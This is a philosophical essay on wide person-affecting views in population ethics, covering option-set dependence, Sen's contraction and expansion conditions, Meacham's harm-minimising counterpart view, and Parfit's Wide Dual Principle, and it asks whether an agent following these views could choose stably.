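# Option-set dependence and cyclic verdicts in wide person-affecting views, and whether an agent bound by them would be stable

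## Wide person-affecting views and the idea of choosing from an option set

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, how many people there will be and how well they will live. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice, and so does a government setting climate policy, because a large enough policy changes who meets whom, and when, and therefore which children are born. Person-affecting views, one family of theories about these choices, start from the idea that what matters morally is how our actions turn out for particular people. Jan Narveson gave this idea its best-known form in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

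A wide person-affecting view accepts that nobody has to create a happy person, and adds that anyone who does create somebody must not create a worse-off person in place of a better-off one. Each claim is attractive on its own, but together they make it hard to work out what an agent may do when it has three options instead of two. This raises the practical question of whether an agent guided by such a view could act steadily.

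### Welfare and neutrality

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham measures how well each whole life goes with a single number, its welfare. Welfare is positive if the life is worth living, negative if it is not, and zero at the boundary. He also assumes that the agent has finitely many options and knows exactly what each would lead to. Real choices rarely meet these conditions, but leaving out chance loses little because the difficulties with wide views arise without it.

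Thornley's 2024 working paper, *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, turns the second half of Narveson's slogan into an exact neutrality principle: all else equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. The principle concerns what we may and must do, not which outcome is better. Suppose we can either create Bobby with a wonderful life at welfare 100 or create no one, and our choice affects nobody else. The neutrality principle permits either option.

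The principle applies only to good lives. Most of its supporters also accept a duty not to create people whose lives would be bad, and philosophers call the combination the Asymmetry. *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* (Thomas 2019) is about this combination.

Intuitions about neutrality conflict. If we decline to create Bobby, no existing person is worse off and there is no Bobby to complain, which supports neutrality. But Bobby's life would contain joy, knowledge and love, the things that make existing lives worth having, and it seems odd that these should count for nothing when we decide whether to create him. Thornley rejects neutrality but treats the two intuitions as equally strong, and so looks for other arguments.

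### Amy or Bobby

The case that Thornley calls One-Shot Non-Identity has two options:

- create Amy, with a barely good life at welfare 1;
- create Bobby, with a wonderful life at welfare 100.

The agent must create either Amy or Bobby, but not both. Many people immediately feel that it should create Bobby. But according to the person-affecting restriction, which Nebel (2019) examines in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, one distribution of welfare is better than another only if it is better for someone. Creating Bobby is not better for Amy, who would then not exist. Nor is it better for Bobby, if we accept the common view that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. So creating Bobby is no better than creating Amy. This strongly suggests that the agent may create Amy, although it does not strictly follow, since a theory of permission could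 draw on something other than betterness. The conflict between this argument and the intuition that the agent should create Bobby is the non-identity problem.

Cases like this are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains why: a different egg and sperm would very probably have made a different person, so even a split-second's delay in conception tends to change who comes into existence. Derek Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who has a child now and gives it a hard life, though one worth living, when she could have waited until 21 and given a child a much better start. Meacham assigns a well-being of 5 to the child she has now, 10 to the child she would have later, and 10 to the girl either way. We want to say that she should have waited for her child's sake, but if she had waited, she would have had a different child and the one she actually has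 would never have existed.

In Parfit's other well-known example, a whole community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves its distant descendants with a much lower quality of life. Those descendants probably would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources.

*Narrow* person-affecting views permit us to create Amy, while *wide* views require us to create Bobby. Both terms come from Parfit, though his own "wide" principle is different. Thornley counts David Heyd, Melinda Roberts and David Boonin among the philosophers who accept the narrow verdict, and Caspar Hare, Meacham and Johann Frick among those who have built wide views to avoid it.

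The narrow verdict has some plausibility in intimate cases. Few of us think our parents did wrong by having us when one of them could have had a healthier child with somebody else. The verdict is much harder to accept for the girl of 14, and harder still for the community that used up its resources, because it implies that a present generation could do almost no wrong to distant people who have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed.

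One could avoid the narrow verdict by giving up person-affecting views altogether. Total utilitarianism, the view that we ought to produce the greatest sum of welfare, implies that the girl should have Bobby. But it also requires us to create happy people whenever doing so raises the total, and it ranks a large enough population of lives barely worth living above a smaller population of excellent ones, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Someone who finds this too demanding and the narrow verdict too lax will want a wide view, which leaves people free not to have children but still requires the girl to wait.

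The wide verdict also has a simple rationale that seems compatible with neutrality. In a discussion of *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter observed that in One-Shot Non-Identity somebody will come into existence whatever the agent does, so it had better be somebody with higher welfare. The commenter imagined a man with two batches of sperm left, each enough for one child, one of which would leave the child blind in one eye. He need not have a child, but if he is going to have exactly one, using that batch looks senseless. The commenter also complained that names like "Amy" and "Bobby" treat hypothetical people as if they already existed. Thornley replied by dropping the names and speaking of two pairs of gametes, one of which would result in a person at welfare 1 and the other in a person at welfare 100, and the choice looks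 the same under that description.

However, the rationale depends on somebody existing whatever the agent does, which is no longer true if the agent also has the option of creating no one. We therefore cannot assess a wide view one pair of options at a time, and it helps to have a way to write down what the view permits in every set of options an agent might face.

### Choice functions

Economists and philosophers use a choice function to represent choosing from a set of options. An agent's option set, S, contains everything the agent could do in one choice. A choice function C takes each option set and returns the options the agent may choose, written C(S). C(S) must contain only options from S, and at least one whenever S is not empty. If C(S) contains several options, the agent may choose any one of them.

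The definition assumes nothing about the agent's mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, machines and institutions lack preferences as states of mind, but we can still interpret their behaviour as choice.

The economist Amartya Sen studied two conditions that tie together an agent's choices from option sets of different sizes.

**Contraction (Sen's alpha)** requires that an option permissible in one set remain permissible in any subset that contains it. If soup is a fine choice from the full menu, it is still fine after the kitchen runs out of fish.

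**Expansion (Sen's beta)** is the condition that if two options are both permissible in a small set, then in any larger set that contains it, either both are permissible or neither is. Suppose two restaurants are tied for the best within walking distance. If we find that we have a car, we may be able to reach a better restaurant, which would rule out both, but having more options should not rule out only one of them.

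An agent that ranks all its options from best to worst, with ties allowed, and always picks a top-ranked one satisfies both conditions. So if an agent violates either condition, no single ranking can explain all its choices.

That need not be a fault. In the encyclopedia's example, a polite dinner guest named Erna declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes it when there is also an orange. This breaks alpha, because the apple is permissible in the larger set and impermissible in the smaller one. Her choices still make sense, because when the orange is there, taking the apple no longer means taking the last piece. In a similar case, a visitor is glad to stay for tea but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer.

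Some defenders of alpha and beta answer that the conditions apply only where a change in the option set gives the agent no new information about how desirable the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* questions how far anyone can draw that line without using criteria much like the conditions themselves. The worry seems fair, and it also applies to wide views. A defender of a wide view can always reply that a new option changes the moral character of the old ones, but must then explain how and for whom.

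Where does a wide view stand? Write N for creating no one, A for creating Amy at 1 and B for creating Bobby at 100. The neutrality principle and the wide verdict between them settle every pair:

| Option set | Permissible |
|---|---|
| {N, A} | N and A |
| {N, B} | N and B |
| {A, B} | B only |

The pairwise verdicts do not settle which options are permissible in {N, A, B}, and no answer satisfies both of Sen's conditions. Suppose A is permissible in that set. Then alpha requires A to be permissible in {A, B}, but it isn't. Suppose instead that A is impermissible. Since N and A are both permissible in {N, A}, beta makes N impermissible too. Since N and B are both permissible in {N, B}, beta then makes B impermissible as well. That leaves no permissible option, which a choice function does not allow.

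The most natural answer is probably that N and B are permissible and A is not. You may have no child or have Bobby, the happier child, but you may not have Amy when you could have had Bobby. This answer satisfies alpha but violates beta, because A and N are both permissible when they are the only options, and adding B makes A impermissible while N remains permissible.

### Cycles, option sets and paths

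Discussions of person-affecting views often run three different things together.

*Cyclic verdicts* concern pairs of options. If "both permissible" means "equally choiceworthy", the table above already contains a cycle: A is at least as choiceworthy as N, N is at least as choiceworthy as B, and B is more choiceworthy than A. A defender may say instead that A and N are not comparable. This removes the cycle but not the conflict with alpha and beta, because those conditions concern only permissibility. Cycles are worse when each option is strictly more choiceworthy than the next. If each of three options is beaten by one of the others, a rule of choosing the best option or any unbeaten option selects nothing.

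Philosophers disagree about how bad such patterns are. Nebel would reject any principle that violated the transitivity of "at least as good as" (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Thomas, who writes out complete theories of the Asymmetry, accepts that "ought to choose A over B" is intransitive and suggests a way to deal with it. The two positions are compatible because Nebel's is about which outcomes are better, Thomas's is about what one ought to choose, and a wide view need not link the two.

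*Option-set dependence* means that the verdict on two options can change when a third is added or removed. It can occur without a cycle. Suppose that Erna would also decline an orange if it were the only fruit offered, and that she would take the apple if she had to take one of the two fruits. Her pairwise choices then form a consistent ranking, with taking no fruit first, the apple second and the orange last, yet she still takes the apple from the full set. A strict cycle in an agent's pairwise verdicts, however, does lead to option-set dependence if the agent must pick something from the whole set. Any option the agent picks would lose to another in a straight choice, so the agent will violate alpha.

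In a sequence of choices, *path dependence* means that what an agent ends up with, or is permitted to end up with, depends on the order in which it met its options or on what it chose earlier. Suppose someone plans to create Bobby but permissibly drops the plan, after which Bobby is no longer available. She then gets the chance to create Amy and permissibly takes it. She has switched from Bobby to Amy in two permissible steps, although switching in one step would have been wrong. Path dependence is often unobjectionable, however. A diner with no preference between two restaurants may eat at whichever she passes first, and a person who keeps a promise lets an earlier choice govern a later one.

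### What stable agency requires

None of these patterns alone shows that an agent has a problem. From here on, "stable agency" means passing three tests.

The agent never accepts what decision theorists call a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it where it began but poorer.

A stable agent is not steered by options it would never take. Thornley retells a story in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie over blueberry, learns that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. A waiter who knew this about him could control which pie he ordered by mentioning pies he would never choose. Erna passes this test because the orange changes something she has reason to care about.

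A stable agent also does not reverse its policy unless something that matters has changed. On a person-affecting view, what matters is who will exist, how well their lives will go, and how the choice affects people who already exist. A planner who protects a resource one year and uses it up the next, with the same people and the same prospects at stake, fails this test even if nobody has exploited the switch.

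An agent can violate Sen's conditions and still pass all three tests. On one answer, N and B are permissible in {N, A, B} and A is not. Adding the option of creating Bobby makes creating Amy impermissible, but creating Bobby is itself permissible, so the agent has not necessarily been swayed by an option it would never take. Whether it has depends on how it chooses among the permissible options. If it would create Amy when the only alternative is creating no one, but would create no one when it could also create Bobby, then someone could prevent Amy's existence by offering the option of creating Bobby, knowing that the agent would turn it down.

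## How a harm-minimising wide view reaches its verdicts

To see what an agent with a wide view would do with three or more options, we need a version of the view that gives a verdict on every option set. Meacham published one in 2012, the Saturating Harm Minimizing View, on which an option is permissible if and only if no other available option does less harm. Thomas describes harm minimisation as the best-known approach to the Asymmetry, and Campbell (2026) writes in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that attempts to explain the Asymmetry by appeal to harm often start from it.

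The view is exact enough to work as a procedure. Its inputs are the outcomes the agent could bring about, the people in each, how well their lives go, and which of them already exist. We match people across outcomes, find the best life each person could have had, add up how far everyone falls short of that in each outcome, and pick the outcome with the smallest total. The matching comes first, but it is easier to understand after the other steps.

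### Harm as a shortfall

This section uses "harm" in Thornley's technical sense, in which a choice harms a person if and only if some other available choice would have left her better off. This is broader than the ordinary sense, in which someone who lets a child drown when he could easily save her arguably does not harm her, although she suffers the harm of death. For this reason, Campbell prefers to say that an option "results in" harm.

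Meacham puts numbers on this with the idea of a peak. A person's peak is the highest welfare she has in any outcome the agent could bring about, and the harm to her in a particular outcome is the distance between her welfare there and her peak. For an option X in an option set S:

harm of X = the sum, over everyone who exists in X, of (her peak in S − her welfare in X)

Suppose the agent can either give two people 10 each, or give the first 15 and the second 0. Their peaks are 15 and 10. The equal option leaves the first person 5 short and the second at her peak, so it does 5 units of harm. The unequal option leaves the first at her peak and the second 10 short, so it does 10 units of harm, and the agent must choose the equal option.

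The rule favours the equal option because its total welfare is greater, 20 against 15, not because it is equal. Whenever the same people exist in every outcome, the sum of their peaks is the same for every option, so the option with the least total shortfall is always the one with the greatest total welfare. Minimising harm therefore amounts to total utilitarianism when the population is fixed. An agent that follows the rule in such cases satisfies both of Sen's conditions, so any instability has to come from choices about who will exist.

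### Why non-existence counts as zero

Meacham counts non-existence as welfare of 0 when he calculates a person's peak, because someone whose life is not worth living can point out that the agent could have avoided creating her. We could instead say that a person has no welfare in outcomes where she never exists, and leave those outcomes out of the calculation. But then someone who exists in only one outcome would always be at her peak, however dreadful her life, and her misery would give the agent no reason against creating her.

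He illustrates the rule with a choice between creating no one and creating two people, one at +5 and one at −5. The happy person's peak is 5, so she has no shortfall. The unhappy person's peak is 0, so she falls 5 short. Creating the pair does 5 units of harm and creating no one does none, so the agent must create no one. Raising the happy person's welfare to 500 would not change the verdict, because she would still be at her peak and add nothing to the sum.

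The Asymmetry follows. If we create one happy person, she is at her peak and the harm is 0. If we don't, nobody exists to fall short and the harm is again 0, so both options are permissible. If we create one miserable person, her welfare is below 0 and the harm is positive, so we must not create her.

The zero can affect the calculation only by raising the peak of a person who exists. A person who does not exist has no shortfall, because the sum covers only "everyone who exists in X". This restriction is the only reason the view permits people not to have happy children. If we also counted the shortfalls of people left out, declining to create somebody at +5 would do 5 units of harm. The sum of peaks would again be the same for every option, so minimising harm would mean maximising total welfare, as total utilitarianism requires.

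Philosophers including John Broome and Gustaf Arrhenius have argued that it makes no sense to say that a person is worse off than if she had never existed. Meacham cites replies by Josh Parsons, Melinda Roberts and Nils Holtug but does not add his own.

### Matching people across outcomes

The rule so far gives a narrow view. If the two possible children of Parfit's 14-year-old girl are different people, each exists in only one outcome and is as well off there as she can be. Neither option does any harm, so the girl may have the child now. To avoid this verdict, Meacham changes who counts as the same person when we compare outcomes.

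He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of what it means to say that something could have happened to a person. According to Lewis, "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some possible person who resembles Bob in the relevant respects is a plumber. Lewis calls such a person a counterpart of Bob. Which respects are relevant varies with the conversation. We treat the two children as counterparts when we say that the girl's child would have had a better start if she had waited, but not when we insist that nobody could have come from a different egg and sperm.

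Meacham does not want the girl's duty to vary with the conversation, so he proposes a fixed way of matching people for moral purposes. For each pair of available outcomes, we match the people in the first with people in the second under four conditions:

1. **One-to-one.** No person has two counterparts in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
2. **Before-t match.** If a person already exists at t, the time of the choice, we match her with the person in the other outcome who has exactly the same history up to t. In ordinary cases, that means we match her with herself.
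3. **Saturation.** We match as many people as possible.
4. **Minimisation.** Among the matchings that satisfy the first three conditions, we use one that gives the first outcome the least harm.

In the girl's case, we match the girl with herself because she already exists. Saturation then requires us to match the two children with each other, since no one else is left.

| Option | Girl | Child | Child's peak | Harm |
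|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child now | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Child later | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Having the child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she must wait.

The second condition protects people who already exist. Suppose Clara is alive and will have a welfare of 10 unless the agent diverts resources from her to create a new person, Dan. Clara would then have 1 and Dan would have 10. Because Clara exists before t, the condition matches her with herself. Her peak is 10, so diverting the resources does 9 units of harm, and the agent must not do it. If we could match people freely, we could match Dan with the Clara who has 10, leave the Clara who has 1 without a counterpart, and find no harm.

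A case that Meacham calls the somewhat-happy addition illustrates the fourth condition. None of the people in it exist yet. The agent can create either one person, *a*, at 10, or two people, *b* at 10 and *c* at 5.

For the first outcome, saturation requires us to match *a* with either *b* or *c*. Her peak is 10 either way, so the first option does no harm.

For the second outcome, saturation requires us to match either *b* or *c* with *a*. If we match *c* with *a*, then *c* has a peak of 10 and falls 5 short. If we match *b* with *a*, then *b* is at her peak of 10. *c* then has no counterpart, so her alternative is 0, her peak is her own 5, and she has no shortfall. Minimisation selects the second matching. Neither option does any harm, so the agent may add the somewhat happy person or not, as the neutrality principle implies.

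The case also shows why we have to match people separately from each outcome's side, because we may match *a* with *c* but not *c* with *a*. Meacham warns against sorting everyone into fixed groups of counterparts for this reason. Often several matchings satisfy all four conditions, but they all lead to the same verdicts, so the agent can use any of them.

Saturation has its largest effect where populations differ greatly in size. Suppose the agent can create either ten people at 100 or a vast population of entirely different people at 1. Without saturation, everyone is at her peak, and the agent may choose either. With saturation, ten members of the vast population have counterparts at 100 and each falls 99 short. Choosing the vast population therefore causes 990 units of harm, and choosing the small one causes none. The agent must choose the small population, however large the other is,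 so the view avoids the repugnant conclusion. But the agent must also choose ten people at 100 over a billion people at 99, because the first choice causes no harm and the second causes 10 units. This result is much less attractive.

### Whether the matching is chosen for its results

The matching depends little on people's identities. The girl's two possible children come from different eggs and sperm, and the fourth condition requires the matching that makes the harm smallest. A critic may well suspect that the four conditions were chosen because they produce the verdicts the view needs.

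Meacham proposes three tests for a way of matching people: it should not vary with context, it should fit our intuitions about who is who, and it should give plausible verdicts when combined with the correct moral theory. He acknowledges that the third test is circular, because we need to know the correct moral theory to judge the matching, but we also judge the theory by the verdicts it gives with the right matching. He therefore suggests judging how plausible the two are as a pair rather than assessing either alone.

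This is a reasonable way to assess a theory, but if the girl's case helped to select the matching, getting that case right is only weak evidence that the matching is correct. Meacham also has a reason for matching people like this that doesn't depend on the verdicts. Parfit reported that our first objection to the girl's decision is that it will probably be worse for her child. People who say this seem to be pairing the two children without having heard of saturation. That is decent support for pairing two possible children of one mother, but much weaker support for pairing ten strangers with ten members of a vast population. For that case, Meacham suggests that we pair people up even when we know they are different because our moral judgements tend to be comparative, but he adds that not much depends on this explanation.

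The four conditions also have an odd result for people who do not exist yet. If, in the ca­se of Clara and Dan, Clara has not been born but will exist whatever the agent does, the before-t match no longer applies to her. We can then match Dan with the Clara who has 10, and the agent may leave Clara at 1 although it could have given her 10. On a view about how our choices turn out for particular people, there should be something wrong with that.

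Meacham accepts that adding matching conditions ahead of the fourth would fit our intuitions about identity better, and he does not claim that his four are the best possible. A condition that matched Clara with herself wherever she exists would bring back the 9 units of harm. Williams, writing on reproductive ethics, uses counterparts differently. He bases a solution to the non-identity problem on three kinds of objective similarity between possible people, which he calls biological, environmental and decisional.

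Meacham allows two readings of the view, which bear on whether it is still person-affecting. On the first, the saturating match is the counterpart relation whenever we are making moral judgements, so it is true in that context that the girl's child could have been better off. On the second, Lewis was right about counterparts, and the moral theory uses a separate relation built for its own purposes. Meacham admits that it would not be unreasonable to call the second version "just a person-affecting-ish view", but replies that if it solves Parfit's problems, it is interesting whatever we call it. He notes that even people who reject counterparts altogether could follow the procedure, though they would have less reason to. The verdicts are the same in every version, so whether an agent could follow them steadily does not depend on whether we call the view person-affecting.

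### Where the option set enters

The simplest case where the option set matters needs only one possible child. At first the agent can create no one or create the child at +5. Then creating her at +10 becomes possible too.

| Option | Harm with two options | Harm with three options |
|---|---|---|
| Create no one | 0 | 0 |
| Create her at +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Create her at +10 | not available | 0 |

With two options, the child's peak is 5, so she has no shortfall and the agent may choose either. With three options, her peak is 10, so creating her at +5 does 5 units of harm and becomes wrong. The agent may still create no one, or create her at +10.

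The child's life at +5 is the same in both choices. Only her peak has changed, because a peak is the maximum over all available outcomes. Any agent looking for the best option has to compare the available ones, but a total utilitarian scores each option by its total welfare, which stays the same when other options are added or removed. For a harm-minimising agent, a new option can change the scores of the old ones, because the definition of harm depends on the option set.

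The verdicts on Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100 follow in the same way. When the agent can create Amy, Bobby or no one, we match Amy with Bobby, and her welfare falls 99 short of his. Creating no one and creating Bobby do no harm, so those two options are permissible and creating Amy is not. These verdicts satisfy alpha and violate beta.

Verdicts in the +5 and +10 case depend on the option set even if the child is the same person in both outcomes, so the dependence doesn't come from matching different people. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Meacham considers matching only people who already exist. Future people with good lives would then always be at their peaks, and creating the child at +5 would remain permissible when the +10 option was added. But parents who could give a child a great life without making anyone worse off would also be free to give that same child a life barely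 worth living, which he finds hard to square with person-affecting intuitions. If we want to say that a child has a complaint when her parents could easily have done better for her, what they may do has to depend on what else they could have done.

Campbell points out that we could measure harm separately against each alternative instead of against a single peak. Suppose Anne would have a life at −10, and the agent could instead give her a life at +10 or not create her. Her harm at −10 is 20 relative to the life at +10 and 10 relative to nonexistence. Under Meacham's method, it is 20. The pairwise figures would not change when a new option appeared, but the agent would need a further rule to get from many comparisons to one choice.

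The option set also affects who is matched with whom. Suppose one outcome contains two future people at welfare level 1, and two alternatives each contain one person at 10 and one at 1. The first outcome does 9 units of harm if we match the same person with both of the people at 10, and 18 if we match a different person with each. Minimising harm requires matching the same person with both, so our choice of counterparts in one alternative constrains our choice in the other.

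Meacham accepts that his view conflicts with a condition much like Sen's beta, and he discusses two defences. The first, from Roberts, is that a full description of an outcome includes what else the agent could have done. Creating the child at +5 when +10 was possible is then a different outcome from creating her at +5 when it was not, so there is no conflict. But on that description no outcome appears in two different choices, so nobody could break the condition, and Meacham does not rely on this defence. The second is that anyone who shares some common intuitions about adding people to a population, and thinks that some option is always permissible, cannot avoid the conflict. This is a reason to tolerate some dependence on the option set, but it does not show that we should tolerate every case that peaks produce.

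The +5 and +10 case is fairly easy to defend, because the new option means the child at +5 would have half the welfare she could have had. This explanation works less well if the agent responds by creating no one. A complaint on the child's behalf makes it wrong to create her at +5, although that life would have been good, and the agent can respect the complaint by not creating her at all. Thornley calls this difficulty "the problem of backfiring complaints", a name taken from the philosopher Joe Horton.

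A case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, which Campbell restates with the numbers below, is harder to defend.

| Option | Anne | Bob | Harm without option 3 | Harm with option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | does not exist | 9 | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | not available | 2,010 |

If only options 1 and 2 are available, the agent must choose option 2, which gives Anne a better life and Bob a good one. Option 3 would be terrible for Anne, and the agent must not choose it. But adding it raises Bob's peak to 1,000, so option 2 now does 990 units of harm and the agent must switch to option 1. Campbell tracks Anne and Bob by name, but Meacham's matching gives the same figures if neither exists yet.

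This breaks alpha, because option 1 is permissible in the set of three and impermissible in the set of two. The view also fails the second test of stable agency, which concerns options the agent would never take. In the +5 and +10 case, the option that changed the verdict was itself permissible. Here, anyone able to add option 3 could move the agent from option 2 to option 1, knowing that the agent would never choose option 3. The defender can't say that the agent switches for Bob's sake, since the switch leaves Anne worse off by 9 and means that Bob never exists.

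## Other wide views and how far each depends on the option set

Ross's case counts against Meacham's way of measuring harm. An agent can conclude that it must create Bobby instead of Amy without measuring harm that way. It might hold that creating Bobby gives someone a larger benefit, that it is better for "your child" (whoever that turns out to be), or that anyone who creates a person has a reason to choose the one whose life would go best. The other available options matter at a different point in each argument, and the first argument gives up neutrality because it treats existence as a benefit.

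### Existence as a benefit

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines a woman, Clare, who can conceive now or wait two months. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that kills it at 40. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Parfit thinks she ought to wait. He explains this by saying that we can benefit people by creating them, which he calls an existential benefit, following Jeff McMahan. Waiting gives someone 80 years of life and conceiving now gives someone else 40, so waiting benefits people more, even though conceiving now is worse for nobody.

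The obvious objection is that a benefit must leave a person better off than she would otherwise have been. Parfit replies that most benefits are good in themselves. He argues from a case in which Sam will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. Creating Sam would be bad for him, although never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. Parfit concludes that if existence can harm someone without such a comparison, it can benefit someone in the same way. A harm-minimiser can resist this step, because Meacham's view counts only shortfalls.

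Parfit's Wide Principle is that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. He calls it "wide" because it covers people who exist in only one of the outcomes. This differs from the meaning of "wide" used so far, which includes the freedom not to create happy people. Parfit's principles imply that it is better, other things equal, if more happy people exist.

A claim about which outcome is better does not settle what we must do, so an agent could accept Parfit's ranking and keep neutrality about permission. But Parfit also proposes that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for no one, would violate no rights and would have no other moral flaw. When the agent can create Bobby or no one, and the choice affects nobody else, creating Bobby meets these conditions. If failing to create a life at 100 makes things go much worse, the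 agent must create him. Parfit does not draw this conclusion about a single child, and real parents can point to the burdens of having one. But the neutrality principle sets such burdens aside, and without them it is hard to see what would make creating no one permissible.

### What the other options change on Parfit's view

Parfit holds that the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on what else we could bring about. It is better if ten people survive than if five do, whether or not anyone could save them. He supports this with a case about three possible people, in which the numbers are the ages they would reach:

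| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 | does not exist |
| 2 | 80 | does not exist | 60 |
| 3 | does not exist | 60 | 80 |

If we consider only the people who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing, our verdicts form a cycle. Outcome 1 is worse than outcome 2 because it is worse for Tom, outcome 2 is worse than outcome 3 because it is worse for Harry, and outcome 3 is worse than outcome 1 because it is worse for Dick.

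They still do so if we count existential benefits but give them less weight than ordinary ones, which Parfit calls the Two-Tier View. Moving from outcome 1 to outcome 2 gives Tom twenty more years and replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty. If Tom's gain counts for more, outcome 2 is better, and the same reasoning applies at the next two steps. *The Time Relative Account of Interests*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, is open to a similar worry, since it holds that reasons to make particular individuals better off are sometimes stronger than reasons to create equal well-being. Parfit gives all these benefits equal weight, so all three outcomes are equally good, since each contains one life of eighty years and one of sixty.

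Parfit's ranking of outcomes is therefore transitive and does not depend on the option set, but what we may do can still depend on that set. Suppose we can either do nothing or save a stranger at great risk to ourselves, and both are permissible. If we could also save two strangers at the same risk, saving only one would be wrong, though doing nothing would still be permissible. This is the same pattern as with no one, Amy and Bobby, and it violates beta. But here the permission to do nothing comes from the risk to the rescuer. An agent that always chose the best outcome on Parfit's ranking would satisfy both of Sen's conditions.

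Parfit also considers a larger departure on behalf of the philosopher Larry Temkin. If only outcomes 1 and 2 are available, perhaps we ought to choose outcome 2, since Tom could complain about outcome 1. If outcome 3 is also available, every outcome gives one person an equally strong complaint, so perhaps all three are permissible. That would violate alpha, because outcome 1 would be permissible when all three outcomes are available but not when only 1 and 2 are. Parfit rejects this as an account of which outcomes are better, but he takes it seriously as an account of which acts are right.

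### Benefits to each person and benefits in total

Parfit had once rejected wide principles because they seemed to imply the repugnant conclusion. On his 2017 solution, the Wide Dual Principle, an outcome can be better either because it gives people a greater total sum of benefits or because it benefits each person more. N people at 100 is better than 2N people at 50, because the totals are equal and each person gets more. 2N people at 100 is also better than N people at 100. The two considerations conflict when the choice is between N people at 100 and 2N at 75, and Parfit leaves that question open. He died within hours of submitting the unfinished draft, so others have had to work out how the principle might handle such conflicts.

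Masny (2019) argues in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* that the principle leads to the repugnant conclusion after all. Parfit judges a million people at welfare level 1,000 to be better than a hundred billion at level 1. The first population's lives are 1,000 times better and the second's total is only 100 times greater, so the advantage in individual lives is ten times the advantage in total benefit. Masny supposes that an advantage in total benefit would also be decisive if it were ten times the advantage in individual lives. Ten trillion people at level 1 have 10,000 times the total of the million at level 1,000, so the larger population would be better. Requiring a hundredfold advantage would only raise the number of people needed.

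One could instead hold that no gain in total benefit can make up for lives more than ten times worse. Masny shows that this view produces a cycle. Suppose the first of three populations has 1,000 people with a quality of life of 100, the second has a million at 10, and the third has a billion at 1. Each step multiplies the total by 100 and divides the quality of life by 10, so the second population is better than the first and the third is better than the second. But lives in the third are 100 times worse than in the first, so the first is better than the third.

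Masny prefers to compare the two advantages directly and rank the outcome with the larger one as better. When everyone in an outcome is equally well off, this means scoring the outcome by multiplying each person's welfare by the total welfare. N people at 100 then score 10,000N and 2N people at 75 score 11,250N, so the second outcome is better. An outcome's score doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the ranking can't contain cycles.

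Unequal outcomes are harder, because it is unclear what "benefiting each person more" means when some lives are better and others worse. Harney (2021) argues in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* that the most plausible reading uses an average, which lets us improve a miserable population by adding others who are also miserable. Suppose ten people exist at −100 and we add ten at −10. The average rises from −100 to −55, while the total falls only from −1,000 to −1,100. If we compare proportions as Masny does, adding the ten miserable people makes the outcome better.

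Masny finds a similar problem with good lives. Adding ten people at 10 to ten people at 100 lowers the average to 55, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 82. On the average reading, adding the one terrible life is better than adding the ten good ones.

He therefore considers a stricter reading. An outcome is better for each person if some people in it are better off than everyone in the other outcome and nobody in it is worse off than anyone there. With equal numbers, it is also enough if we can pair people so that some do better and none do worse. If neither outcome is better or equal in this respect, the total decides. Masny says that a cycle would need at least three considerations that can fail to yield a comparison, so Parfit's two are safe. But adding one outcome to an example of his does produce a cycle:

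- X: a million people at 1,000;
- Y: a million people at 1,000 and one person at 1;
- Z: a hundred billion people at 2.

X is better than Z, because its lives are 500 times better and its total is only 200 times smaller. In Y, one person is worse off than everyone in Z, so the two are compared by total, and Z is better. X and Y are also compared by total, and Y is better by one unit. The three verdicts therefore form a cycle.

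The average reading avoids this cycle because it still gives each of these outcomes a fixed score, but it ranks the terrible life above the ten good ones. Parfit could not accept the stricter reading with the total as a tie-breaker, since he insists that betterness is transitive. Masny notes that in earlier work Parfit allowed two outcomes to be imprecisely equal, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equally good. Parfit does not use that idea to avoid the cycle in the 2017 essay, although he warns there that numbers make welfare look more exact than it is.

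### Better for "your child"

We can truly tell Clare that conceiving now would be worse for her child. Parfit points out that "her child" then means whoever turns out to be her child (the *de dicto* reading), not a particular person (the *de re* reading). He thinks this ambiguity has led people to overlook the non-identity problem. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, uses the same ambiguity to solve it. In Hare's summary, what matters is sometimes what would have happened to the person in your position, even if that person never exists.

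This kind of concern is familiar. A couple who fit a stair gate before they conceive are doing it for their child, although no particular child exists yet. The same concern gives Clare a reason to wait, and we don't have to claim that existence benefits anyone.

If every option gives Clare exactly one child, we can rank the options by how well that child's life would go, and adding another such option doesn't change the ranking. Creating no one can't be ranked this way because there would be no child. A defender can therefore add neutrality, which gives the familiar pairwise verdicts on no one, Amy and Bobby. If Clare must not choose an option when another would be better for "your child", then with all three options available she may create Bobby or no one, but not Amy. Whether she may create Amy therefore depends on whether Bobby is also an option, even though the ranking of possible children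 stays fixed.

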